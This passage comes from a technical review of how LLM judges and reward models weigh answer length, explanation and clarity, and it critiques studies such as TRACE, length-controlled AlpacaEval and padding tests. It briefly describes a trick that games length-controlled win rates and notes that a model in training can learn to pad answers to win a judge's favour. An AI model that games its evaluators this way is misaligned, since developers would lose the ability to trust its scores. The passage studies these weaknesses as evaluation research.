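Thirteen models then judged the same pairs. Seven were general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, four were trained specifically to judge, and two were reward models. The researchers showed each pair in both orders to detect position bias.

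To explain the disagreements, the researchers listed ways in which the responses differed. GPT-4o read batches of response pairs and proposed some of the items. Three engineers reviewed 30 pairs per setting and wrote down why they preferred one response, and a model turned their reasons into more items. After duplicates were merged, each setting had ten rubric items, such as "Code Explanation and Clarity" in chat or "Robustness and Error Handling" in edits.

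GPT-5.1 then scored every pair on every item: −1 if response A met the item better, 1 if response B did, and 0 if they were equal. With these scores s₁ to s₁₀, a logistic regression estimates how strongly each item goes with a choice of B:

log-odds of choosing B = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₁₀s₁₀

The researchers fitted one regression to the human choices and a separate one to each judge's. For each item, they compared the two coefficients:

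gap = b(judge) − b(humans)

A positive gap means the judge gives the item more weight than people do. GPT-5's gap for code explanation in chat was 0.355. If people were indifferent to that item, this gap would lead GPT-5 to choose the better-explained of two otherwise equal replies about 59% of the time.

The best judge in each setting agreed with the developers 6 to 18 points more often than chance, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the answers swapped places. The researchers pooled all 13 judges and found a significant gap on eight of the 30 items, the main ones of which are in the table. The third column shows how often a majority of annotators predicted the user's choice across 30 pairs, with 95% intervals for a sample of that size in brackets.

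| Setting | Best judge's agreement with users | Annotators' agreement with users | Judges gave more weight to | Judges gave less weight to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 83.3% (66–93%) | Functional and logical alignment | Explicitness and clarity |
| Chat | 67.4% (Atla Selene 1, 70B) | 70.0% (52–83%) | Code explanation and clarity | Domain-specific detail |
| Edits | 56.1% (Skywork Critic) | 66.7% (49–81%) | No single main item | Explicitness and clarity |

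Leaving out inconsistent verdicts makes some judges look more accurate than they are. Atla Selene's accuracy in chat is 67.4% on consistent verdicts but 24.4% over all pairs. If the second figure counts inconsistent verdicts as wrong, as seems likely, the judge was consistent on only about 36% of pairs. GPT-5 mini scored slightly lower on consistent verdicts, at 65.6%, but it is the more useful grader because it scored 57.6% over all pairs.

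Standard tests for judges would not have predicted these results. Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on RewardBench, a benchmark for judges and reward models, but only 56.1% on edits, even with its inconsistent verdicts left out.

### The direction depends on the setting

In chat, judges gave more weight to code explanations than developers did. The gap was significant for GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Skywork Critic, and ranged from 0.28 to 0.36. Mittal and colleagues summarise this as judges preferring longer explanations and people shorter ones, but the item contrasts clear, detailed explanations with ones that lack clarity and detail, so it measures more than length. Length also varied most in chat, where the code in a typical pair of replies differed by 123 lines, compared with 9 for edits and 5 for completions.

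In edits, the bias was in the opposite direction. The researchers suggest that judges checked whether a response had made the requested change correctly and minimally, while developers also saw the edit as a chance to make the code clearer. The relevant item, "Explicitness and Clarity", favours code with comments and descriptive names, such as `active_users = len(u)` over `a = len(u)`. A developer who asked only for a bug fix might welcome a better variable name, while a judge with a strict view of scope would give it no credit.

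On edits, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B gave clarity significantly less weight than developers did (gaps of −0.53 and −0.43), but Skywork Critic gave it more (0.49). Raising the weight on clarity for every judge would therefore move Skywork Critic further from developers.

A similar disagreement arose in one small case of code completion. A programmer needed a function that counts how many days in a row a share price has stayed at or below today's. One suggestion handled the first day as a separate, explicit case, and the other used a single loop for every day. The programmer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred the simpler single loop.

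The items closest to scope and length showed no significant gap between any individual judge and the developers. These items were "Brevity and Conciseness" in edits, "Conciseness and Simplicity" in completion, and "Focus and Conciseness" in chat, which contrasts making only the requested change with including irrelevant details. "Robustness and Error Handling" in edits also showed no significant gap, even though the paper opens with an example in which a judge preferred a more robust edit and the developer a less robust one. With 500 choices per setting, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Still, TRACE gives better evidence that judges and developers disagree about explanation and clarity than that they disagree about unrequested features.

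### How much weight the coefficients can bear

The human ceiling in TRACE is estimated from 30 pairs per setting. For edits, 20 matches out of 30 are compatible with a true rate from 49% to 81%, a range that includes the best judge's 56%. The intervals for chat and completion also include the best judges' scores. The sample is therefore too small to establish that people predict each other's choices better than these judges do, though they may well. The dataset also can't be used for either of the replacement tests described above, because they need three or more human labels per item and each pair has only one user's choice.

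The significance tests for individual judges are also lenient. They count a judge as different from the human reviewers when its 95% interval excludes the human coefficient. This treats the human coefficient as exact, although it is estimated from the same 500 or so pairs and has its own error. That error affects the comparisons for all 13 judges, so if the human coefficient for explanation happens to be too low, every judge will seem to overrate explanation, and pooling the judges won't correct it. Of the 390 comparisons (13 judges on 30 items), 35 were significant, and chance alone would produce about 20, so the pattern across judges is stronger evidence than any single gap.

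Coefficients from separate regressions are also hard to compare because they shrink when choices are noisy. Someone who picks a completion in the middle of other work may sometimes choose almost at random, which pulls all the human coefficients towards zero. A more consistent judge with the same priorities would have larger coefficients and appear to overrate whatever people like. Noise in the human choices can't easily explain why judges gave domain-specific detail in chat less weight than people did, but it might account for some of the positive gaps.

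Even a well-measured coefficient shows only a correlation. Replies with longer explanations may also have better formatting or more reliable code, and if the rubric doesn't capture those qualities, the coefficient for explanations will include their effect. Adding length to such a regression helps only if the regression also includes the other qualities. A stronger test would change one thing in a response and keep the rest the same.

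The scores for the rubric items come from GPT-5.1, so they also depend on how one model judges clarity. When the researchers repeated the scoring, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91, which shows that GPT-5.1 is consistent but not that developers would score the pairs the same way. If related models judge clarity as GPT-5.1 does, its scores will predict their choices better than they predict people's. Three of the four judges with a significant gap for explanation in chat are OpenAI models, like GPT-5.1. Having people score even 100 pairs would show whether this matters.

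The judges and the users also had different instructions. The judges' prompts mentioned relevance, accuracy and style, and included an instruction not to let length affect the verdict, while the users picked what they wanted. That instruction should, if anything, have weakened the judges' preference for long explanations in chat, so a judge without it might show a larger gap.

In the completion data, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases where the user took the second suggestion, to avoid counting people who accept the first without reading the second. The remaining choices are more deliberate, but programmers who look past the first suggestion may be more particular than others.

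### When people prefer longer answers too

People also prefer longer answers in speech. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that hold spoken conversations. People listened to two anonymous replies, picked the one that was better on a stated ability, such as reasoning or recognising emotion, and briefly explained their choice. After filtering out poor-quality work, the researchers kept 1,602 of 1,912 comparisons. Three LLM judges also compared pairs of replies.

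| Evaluator | Chose the longer reply (95% interval) | Longer minus shorter, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 56.5% (53.6–59.3%) | +12.9 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% (55.2–59.0%) | +14.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 52.0% (50.1–53.9%) | +4.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% (56.7–60.6%) | +17.3 |

The paper concludes that LLM judges overvalue verbosity, comparing a figure of 17.3 points for the judges with 12.9 for the listeners. But 17.3 is the highest of the three judges' figures, and their average is 11.9, slightly below the listeners'. Even Qwen-Omni-Turbo chose the longer reply only 2.1 percentage points more often than people did, a difference within the sampling error. Gemini-2.5-pro differed most clearly from the listeners, by 4.5 points in the other direction.

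All three judges chose the longer reply more than 50% of the time. Two of them chose it about as often as the human listeners did, and the third chose it less often. The comparison with the listeners is approximate, because the listeners and the judges assessed different numbers of pairs, and probably not exactly the same ones.

Length here is measured in seconds of speech. A listener can't skim a spoken reply the way a developer skims a patch, so the figures shouldn't be used as a baseline for written answers or code. Some of the listeners' preference may also reflect quality, since Du and colleagues found that very short replies did poorly. Beyond a minimum length, though, the extra material was often repetitive or off topic.

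## Estimating the length effect in existing scores

A team can estimate how much length contributed to a model's past verdicts without generating new answers. It needs the length of each answer, and the better methods also need human verdicts on the same answers. The drawback is that nobody assigned the lengths at random, so longer answers may differ from shorter ones in many other ways.

### Why a simple correlation misleads

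The quickest check is to correlate length with score. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers, using whatever marking guidance the exam boards had published. Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher. The median rank correlation, which compares the answers' order by length with their order by score, was between +0.60 and +0.74 for every judge.

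This looks like a strong length bias only when considered on its own. Sonnet's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's (about 520 characters against 230), but their mean scores were almost the same, at 0.868 of full marks for Sonnet and 0.875 for Luna. Luna's three sets of answers barely differed in length, yet their mean scores ranged from 0.790 to 0.934.

Both results can hold if a complete answer takes more words than an incomplete one, and if some writers use more words than others for the same content. Suppose a question has three criteria, and two writers each answer it three times. The terse writer uses 100 characters per criterion and the wordy one 230.

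| Criteria met | Terse writer | Wordy writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 100 characters | 230 characters |
| 2 of 3 | 200 characters | 460 characters |
| 3 of 3 | 300 characters | 690 characters |

A judge that counts the criteria each answer meets and ignores length gives both writers the same average, 2 out of 3. The rank correlation between length and score across the six answers is still +0.72, but only because meeting more criteria takes more text.

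Lin concludes that the judges had no preference for length. The comparison between writers supports this, but it rests on two models. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse and the judges gave them extra credit for length, the averages could also come out equal. No human marked the answers, so this possibility remains. A comparison between writers can therefore miss a real length bias, just as a correlation within questions can suggest one when the judges have none.

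### Splitting accuracy by length

If each pair has a known right answer, a team can calculate the judge's accuracy separately for pairs where the longer answer is right and pairs where the shorter one is:

accuracy split = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

When human choices define the right answer, this equals Saito and colleagues' measure of length bias. The right answers can instead come from an answer key, which keeps people's own preference for length out of the result.

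*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) calculates the split for judges that compare answers to questions about images. GPT-4o's split was 32.9 points on one benchmark, with human preferences as the standard.

A judge with no preference for length can still show a positive split if the pairs where the longer answer is right are easier to judge. Suppose such a judge is right on 90% of clear cases and 60% of close ones. If clear cases make up 80% of the pairs where the longer answer is right but only 20% of the pairs where the shorter one is right, the judge's accuracy will be 84% on the first group and 66% on the second. Difficulty alone causes this 18-point split. A team with several human votes per pair can check for this by comparing only pairs on which the reviewers were about equally divided.

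### Comparing the judge's length slope with people's

A regression can take account of several influences at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Each row of data is one verdict by one grader, human or LLM, on one pair of answers. In simplified notation, their model for pairwise grading is:

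log-odds(first answer wins) = a + m(models compared) + g(grader) + s(grader) × length difference

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%. The term m accounts for one model being better than another, and g accounts for a grader's general tendency to choose the first-listed model. The length difference is the first answer's length minus the second's. Each grader has its own length slope, s, which is the coefficient of the length difference.

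Suppose length is measured in standard deviations, and the regression gives a slope of 0.2 for people and 0.5 for the judge. If two otherwise evenly matched answers differ in length by one standard deviation, people would choose the longer one 55% of the time and the judge 62%. The judge's length bias relative to people is the difference between the slopes, 0.3. A regression on the judge's verdicts alone would give 0.5, which includes people's own preference for length and any real quality that comes with it.

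Subtracting the slopes helps because both graders grade the same pairs, so if the longer answers are better on average, both slopes rise. The method assumes that the judge and the people detect quality equally well. If the judge is better at following a long but correct proof, its slope will be steeper because it is more accurate.

With several human graders and several LLM judges, the regression can estimate an average slope for each group as well as a slope for each grader. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues use this two-group structure to compare how generous humans and LLMs are overall, and the same structure works for length. It also avoids a problem in their length example, which treats a person and an LLM judge as members of one population. Using a single population steadies the estimates when data are scarce, but it pulls the two slopes together, which shrinks the difference a team wants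 to measure.

To use the method, a team would:

1. Fit the regression with and without the length slopes, and check which version better predicts verdicts it wasn't fitted to.
2. Calculate the difference between the judge's slope and the human one, with an interval for its uncertainty.
3. Compare that interval with a range of differences that the team decided beforehand were too small to matter. The paper mentions a common convention of ±0.18 in log-odds, which is about 4.5 percentage points when the choice is close to even.

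For pointwise scores, an ordered logistic regression, which handles ranked categories such as 1 to 10, replaces the pairwise version. It uses the answer's length instead of the difference in length between two answers.

The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they show how to do the analysis but provide no evidence about real judges. Like TRACE's coefficients, the human slope shrinks when people choose inconsistently.

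### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known correction came a year earlier and uses only the judge's verdicts. It was designed for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the fixed baseline. A model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to these verdicts. In simplified notation:

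log-odds(judge prefers the model) = M + c × tanh(d / s) + I

M is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline, and I adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The middle term is the length effect, where d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and c is a coefficient fitted for that model. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length has less effect.

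The correction removes the middle term, calculates a probability for each instruction from M + I, and averages the results. The average estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length.

Suppose a model has a raw win rate of 60% and a length coefficient of 0.5, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. This example treats all instructions as alike to simplify the arithmetic.

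1. The log-odds of 60% are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.
2. The length term is 0.5 × tanh(1) = 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.381.
3. Removing it leaves 0.405 − 0.381 = 0.024.
4. Log-odds of 0.024 correspond to a win rate of about 51%.

The correction removes almost all of this model's lead. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the correction can't exceed 0.5 in log-odds for this model, so even much longer answers would not lower its score below about 48%.

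The correction made the benchmark much harder to manipulate. Instructions to be concise lowered the baseline model's raw win rate against its own standard answers to 22.9%, and instructions to give as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the win rate of an older version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places in the ranking.

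The ranking also moved closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues compared the correction with two simpler ones.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation between concise, standard and verbose prompts | Points gained by cutting bad answers short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
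| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Raw win rate divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of the win rates on longer and on shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The improvement from 0.94 to 0.98 rests on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so it could partly be luck.

The last column describes a way to cheat. A developer cuts nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at equal length. Applied to GPT-4's answers, this trick turned a win rate of 3.7% into 25.9%. A penalty on large length coefficients reduced that to 12.2%, still more than three times the real figure.

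A length-controlled win rate gives no credit for length, but people may have good reason to prefer a longer answer. When they do, the win rate will differ from human preference even if the judge's verdicts match it.

### When length carries information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object to treating length as the cause of a judge's preference. They divide the quality of an answer, as a grader perceives it, into two parts:

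- **Desirability** covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and doesn't depend on length.
- **Information mass** is the amount of information in the answer. It usually increases with length, and the researchers estimate it with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

On this account, length matters because longer answers usually contain more information. To test this, the researchers pasted three copies of GPT-4's answer together, and they used GPT-4 as the judge in all comparisons. The tripled answer added no information, and it won less than half its comparisons with the original. Answers to a prompt that asked for detail won more often than the originals, and concise answers won less often.

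The AdapAlpaca benchmark compares answers of about the same length instead of applying a statistical correction. For each AlpacaEval instruction, GPT-4 wrote five reference answers, one for each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. The benchmark compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band. The table gives GPT-4's win rates under three prompts, first against the ordinary baseline answers and then against the length-matched references.

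| Prompt given to GPT-4 | People | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched lengths | Judge, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The raw judge's scores were within about 5 points of people's on every row, while the length-controlled figure was off by 7 to 24 points. The raw judge rated both concise and detailed answers more favorably than people did, so its errors don't reflect a general preference for length.

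Hu and colleagues take the misses as evidence against length control. This is fair only if the aim is to predict what people prefer, because a length-controlled win rate is meant to compare answers of equal length. The matched comparisons are a fairer test because they also compare answers of equal length. The two methods nearly agree on the detailed answers (54.1% and 55.4%). The length-controlled figure is 7 points higher than the matched one on the concise answers and 8 points lower on the last row, so the correction seems to have gone too far in both directions.

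Matching can make the reference easier to beat, because a model writing to a word quota may have to pad its answer or leave something out. GPT-4 wrote and judged all the answers and references in the table, so other models might produce a different pattern.

Matching lengths is still useful for checking whether a model has improved or just become wordier. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It raised the raw win rate of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model by 8.3 points and made its answers 45% longer. Against references of matched length, the gain was still 7.0 points. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gain fell from 4.7 points to 3.2.

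### What a length adjustment gets wrong

A length adjustment removes deserved credit when the request needs a long answer. Suppose a user asks how to install a program on Windows, macOS and Linux. One answer covers only Windows in 100 words, and another covers all three systems in 300. If a judge prefers the second, a regression on many such requests will show that longer answers win, and the adjustment will lower the complete answer's score. The same would happen in the example of the terse and wordy writers, even though the judge there ignored length.

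To tell length bias from a preference for complete answers, a team needs reviewers to record how many of the requested items each answer covers, and then add that count to the regression. The length slope will then estimate the extra credit for length among equally complete answers. Recording coverage takes more work than counting words.

Adjusting for length can also leave undeserved credit in place. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label which of two answers was more informative, meaning it went further beyond a minimal reply, and then split judges' accuracy by informativeness instead of length. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people on 85.3% of pairs when people had chosen the more informative answer, but on only 26.3% when they had chosen the less informative one. Restricting the benchmark to pairs of nearly equal length reduced this 59.0-point gap only to 44.6 points. Across four judges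 and two benchmarks, the gap after this restriction was between 26 and 46 points.

GPT-4o's label may partly reflect its own preferences, which would inflate its result as a judge, but two judges from other companies also had large gaps. The judges often chose a more detailed answer that contradicted the image. These pairs therefore show a preference for detail over correctness, and the preference for detail may be weaker when the extra detail is true. Clearly, though, judges can favor extra content even when the answers are equally long.

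A length adjustment can't measure scope because it uses only the lengths of the answers. It applies the same correction to 40 lines of required tests as to 40 lines of an unrequested retry wrapper. It also can't detect the problem in the earlier example, where a spelling correction also changes a timeout. That patch is the same length as one that only corrects the spelling, so d and tanh(d) are both zero, and the correction is zero whatever the coefficient. If the patch deleted an unrelated safety check instead of changing the timeout, it would be shorter, and an adjustment for a judge that favors longer answers would raise its score.

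### What leaderboards do now

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, adopted a similar correction in August 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the research group behind the site, announced "style control". Arena ranks models with a Bradley–Terry regression, which turns the results of pairwise votes into one strength score per model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for answer length and for the number of headers, bold passages and lists. Their length term, before rescaling, is:

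(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing the length difference between two answers by their combined length makes it proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

Length had by far the largest effect of the four. With all of them controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Because people cast these votes, the correction removes a human preference, and the adjusted ranking no longer simply reflects what users chose. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that length may be associated with real quality, for instance when an answer to a reasoning question shows its working. They say that separating the two would require randomised trials.

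Other leaderboards have used the same approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for response length, formatting and loading time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena added two more terms in May for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for an advantage to the answer on the left, and the other corrects for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

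Arena also measures some agent failures directly, through an Alignment Index it launched in October 2026 based on real sessions. These failures include unauthorised actions, which an agent can take without making its answer longer.

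## Testing a judge with padded and shortened answers

A controlled test changes an answer's length on purpose, which avoids the main weakness of existing scores, that the longer answers may simply be better. For prose, the test compares each answer with a padded version and with a truncated one, which loses information. (Code needs a different test, in which the researcher inserts working but unrequested material.)

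### The procedure

1. Collect correct, complete answers to the kinds of question that the judge will grade.
2. Write a padded version of each answer that makes the same claims in at least twice as many words.
3. Write a truncated version that leaves out something the question needs.
4. Have the judge compare the padded version with the original, and the original with the truncated version. Run each comparison in both orders.
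5. Count a win only if the judge picks the same version in both orders. Count anything else as a tie.

For the question "Can I freeze cooked rice?", the three versions might be:

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Original | "Yes. Cool it within an hour, freeze it in portions, and reheat it until it is steaming hot." |
| Padded | "Yes, you can freeze cooked rice. Rice that you have cooked can go in the freezer. Cool it within an hour, so that no more than an hour passes before it is cool. Then freeze it in portions, and reheat it until it is steaming hot." |
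| Truncated | "Yes. Cool it within an hour." |

The result of the first comparison is a padding score:

padding score = (pairs won by the padded version − pairs won by the original) / all pairs

If the padded version wins 45 of 100 pairs, the original wins 25, and 30 are ties, then the score is +0.20. The result of the second comparison is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the original over the truncated version. For a pointwise judge, the average difference in scores replaces the count of wins.

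A language model can write the padded versions. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted one to lengthen answers without adding information "beyond the scope of the original answer". They also ran the judge a second time on the unaltered answers, because some verdicts change between runs on identical answers. If 8% of verdicts change on a plain repeat and 12% change after padding, padding accounts for about 4 percentage points.

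### Reading the two results together

| Padded against original | Original against truncated | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the padded version | Picks the original | The judge rewards length. It may or may not also notice missing content. |
| Ties, or leans slightly towards the original | Picks the original | The judge responds to content and gives no credit for filler. |
| Picks the original | Picks the truncated version | The judge rewards brevity, even when the short answer is incomplete. |
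| Ties | Ties, or picks at random | The judge isn't responding to length or completeness. |
| Picks the padded version | Picks at random | Something other than length may differ between the versions, so check the rewrites. |

The second row is the best result, even with a slight lean towards the original.

The first row is ambiguous because a judge that always picks the longer answer gets every truncation pair right. A high truncation score therefore doesn't show that the judge detects missing content. A team can check by adding a third comparison, between a short correct answer and a long wrong one. A judge that responds to content will pick the short answer, even though a preference for length would favor the long one.

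### Results for five judges

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early padding test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the repetitive version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) grouped pairs of answers by the length of the worse answer relative to the better one, and found that the judge's accuracy fell once the worse answer was more than twice as long. They tested only one judge for this, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and the answers differed in more than length, so other judges may have a different threshold or none.

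*Judging the Judges* tested five judges on both padded and truncated answers. It came out in April 2026, but the tests ran between April and June 2025, so the judges are older models. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions on maths, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions, then expanded them without adding new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. For the truncation test, a program cut 25 other answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length, always at the end of a sentence.

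The first padding column in the table gives the result with a simple prompt. The next two columns are for more elaborate prompts.

| Judge | Padding score, simple prompt | Padding score, step-by-step reasoning | Padding score, combined method | Picked the complete answer over the truncated one (simple prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
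| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, three judges favoured the longer answer. If Llama never called a tie, its +0.44 means it picked the longer answer in 36 of the 50 pairs. Claude favoured the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one. Without ties, a judge with no preference would show a difference at least that large about half the time, so the evidence that Claude prefers concise answers is weak.

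The padding also failed in 16 of the 50 pairs, where the "expanded" answer came out shorter than the original. The study kept these pairs and scored whichever answer was longer, so picking the original counted as favouring length. If a judge did this in all 16 pairs, which is the worst case, removing them would leave Llama with a net lead of 6 for the longer answer in the other 34 pairs, Gemini Pro with a net lead of 4 for the longer answer, and Gemini Flash with a net lead of 4 for the shorter one. The finding is therefore better supported for Llama and Gemini Pro than for Flash.

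The truncation test was easy because the cut removed more than half of each answer. A judge that passes it might still fail to detect when an answer is missing one important step.

### Attempts to reduce the preference

*Judging the Judges* compared several ways of making a judge more reliable. Its main results cover four:

- **Order swap.** The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a contradiction counts as a tie.
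- **Rubric.** The judge scores accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning from 1 to 5 before giving a verdict.
- **Step-by-step reasoning.** The judge writes out an analysis before the verdict.
- **Combined method.** The judge uses the rubric and step-by-step reasoning, in both orders.

The study also tried giving the judge a reference answer and taking majority votes, either across repeated runs of one model or across models from different companies.

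None of these methods reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge. Step-by-step reasoning left Gemini Pro's padding score unchanged and moved the other four judges towards longer answers. The combined method lowered Gemini Pro's score by 0.08 and raised the others' scores. Swapping the order changed padding scores by up to 0.16. With only 50 pairs, most of these changes could be noise, but there is no sign that asking a judge to reason more stops it from rewarding filler. The paper suggests that an elaborate prompt may make the longer answer seem more thorough. A rubric that gives points for completeness and depth could have the same effect.

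The methods did more for overall accuracy. The table shows the change in accuracy from the simple prompt, in percentage points, with the lowest and highest results among the five judges. MT-Bench contains human choices between models' answers to 80 prompts. LLMBar contains pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

| Method | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Accuracy on LLMBar |
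|---|---|---|
| Order swap | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
| Rubric | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.2 to +7.2 | 0.0 to +13.0 |
| Combined method | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

The order swap does badly on LLMBar because it turns contradictory verdicts into ties, and a tie is never correct there. The same rule is useful in a padding test, where a tie may well be the right answer.

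The combined method gave Claude, Gemini Flash and Llama their highest agreement with people on MT-Bench, but it also shifted all three towards longer answers in the padding test. A team that chose its prompt by human agreement alone could therefore pick a judge that is more likely to prefer padded answers. Teams need to rerun the padding test after any change to the prompt.

### Why a second study found almost no effect

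Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine companies on 2,391 MT-Bench pairs and found almost no preference for length. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues infer that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over the past two generations of models.

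Newer models can't explain the disagreement with *Judging the Judges*, because all five of that study's judges were also among the 21.

| Judge | Padding score | Correlation between length and verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two studies measured different things. The padding score measures how a judge responds when someone lengthens an answer and tries to keep everything else the same. The correlation uses answers from different models, which also differ in correctness, relevance and clarity. These differences decide most verdicts, so a preference for length may matter only when two answers are about equally good.

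A rough calculation shows how much this can shrink the effect. Of the 400 MT-Bench pairs used in *Judging the Judges*, people called 97 (24%) a tie. Suppose Llama leans towards the longer answer by 0.44 on the ties, and length is unrelated to its verdicts on the other pairs. Its lean across all the pairs would then be 0.24 × 0.44, or about 0.11. It would be smaller if the natural answers differed less in length than the padded ones did, or if some long answers lost because they rambled.

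Even so, 0.11 is ten times the largest correlation that Norman and colleagues report, so dilution may not be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is how the calculation combined the two orders. Swapping two answers reverses the sign of their length difference, so a calculation that reversed the verdict but not the length difference would cancel the effect and give a figure near zero for any judge. Anyone repeating the measurement should check this first. They should also calculate the same correlation for the human verdicts, since a judge with a correlation of zero could still favour short answers more than people do.

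The correlations are also too small to rank the judges. With 2,391 pairs, sampling error alone is about 0.02, larger than any of the correlations. Norman and colleagues caution that their result covers only one pairwise prompt, and they turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning.

Position bias may have affected Gemini 2.5 Flash's padding score in *Judging the Judges*. Judges in that study showed almost no preference for either position when the two answers were identical. But when the answers differed, Norman and colleagues found that Flash chose one position 62.5% of the time. *Judging the Judges* put the longer answer first in 34 of its 50 padding pairs, and with the simple prompt it showed each pair in only one order. The same bias there could have raised or lowered Flash's padding score by about 0.09.

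Norman and colleagues recommend giving length bias less prominence when validating judges. That may be reasonable for ranking a fixed set of answers like those in MT-Bench. It's riskier for a judge used in training, because the model being trained can learn to pad its answers even if the original set contained few padded ones. Neither the correlation nor a length-controlled win rate shows how a judge would score padding it hasn't yet been given.

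### Reward models that penalise long answers

A test should also look for a bias towards short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model should score both versions of the correct answer above the wrong one.

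| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |

The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose. AllenAI's model lost 25 points, which left it only slightly better than chance. The older DeBERTa model did better, but only because it gave the longer answer a higher score. When the answers were similar in length, it did no better than chance.

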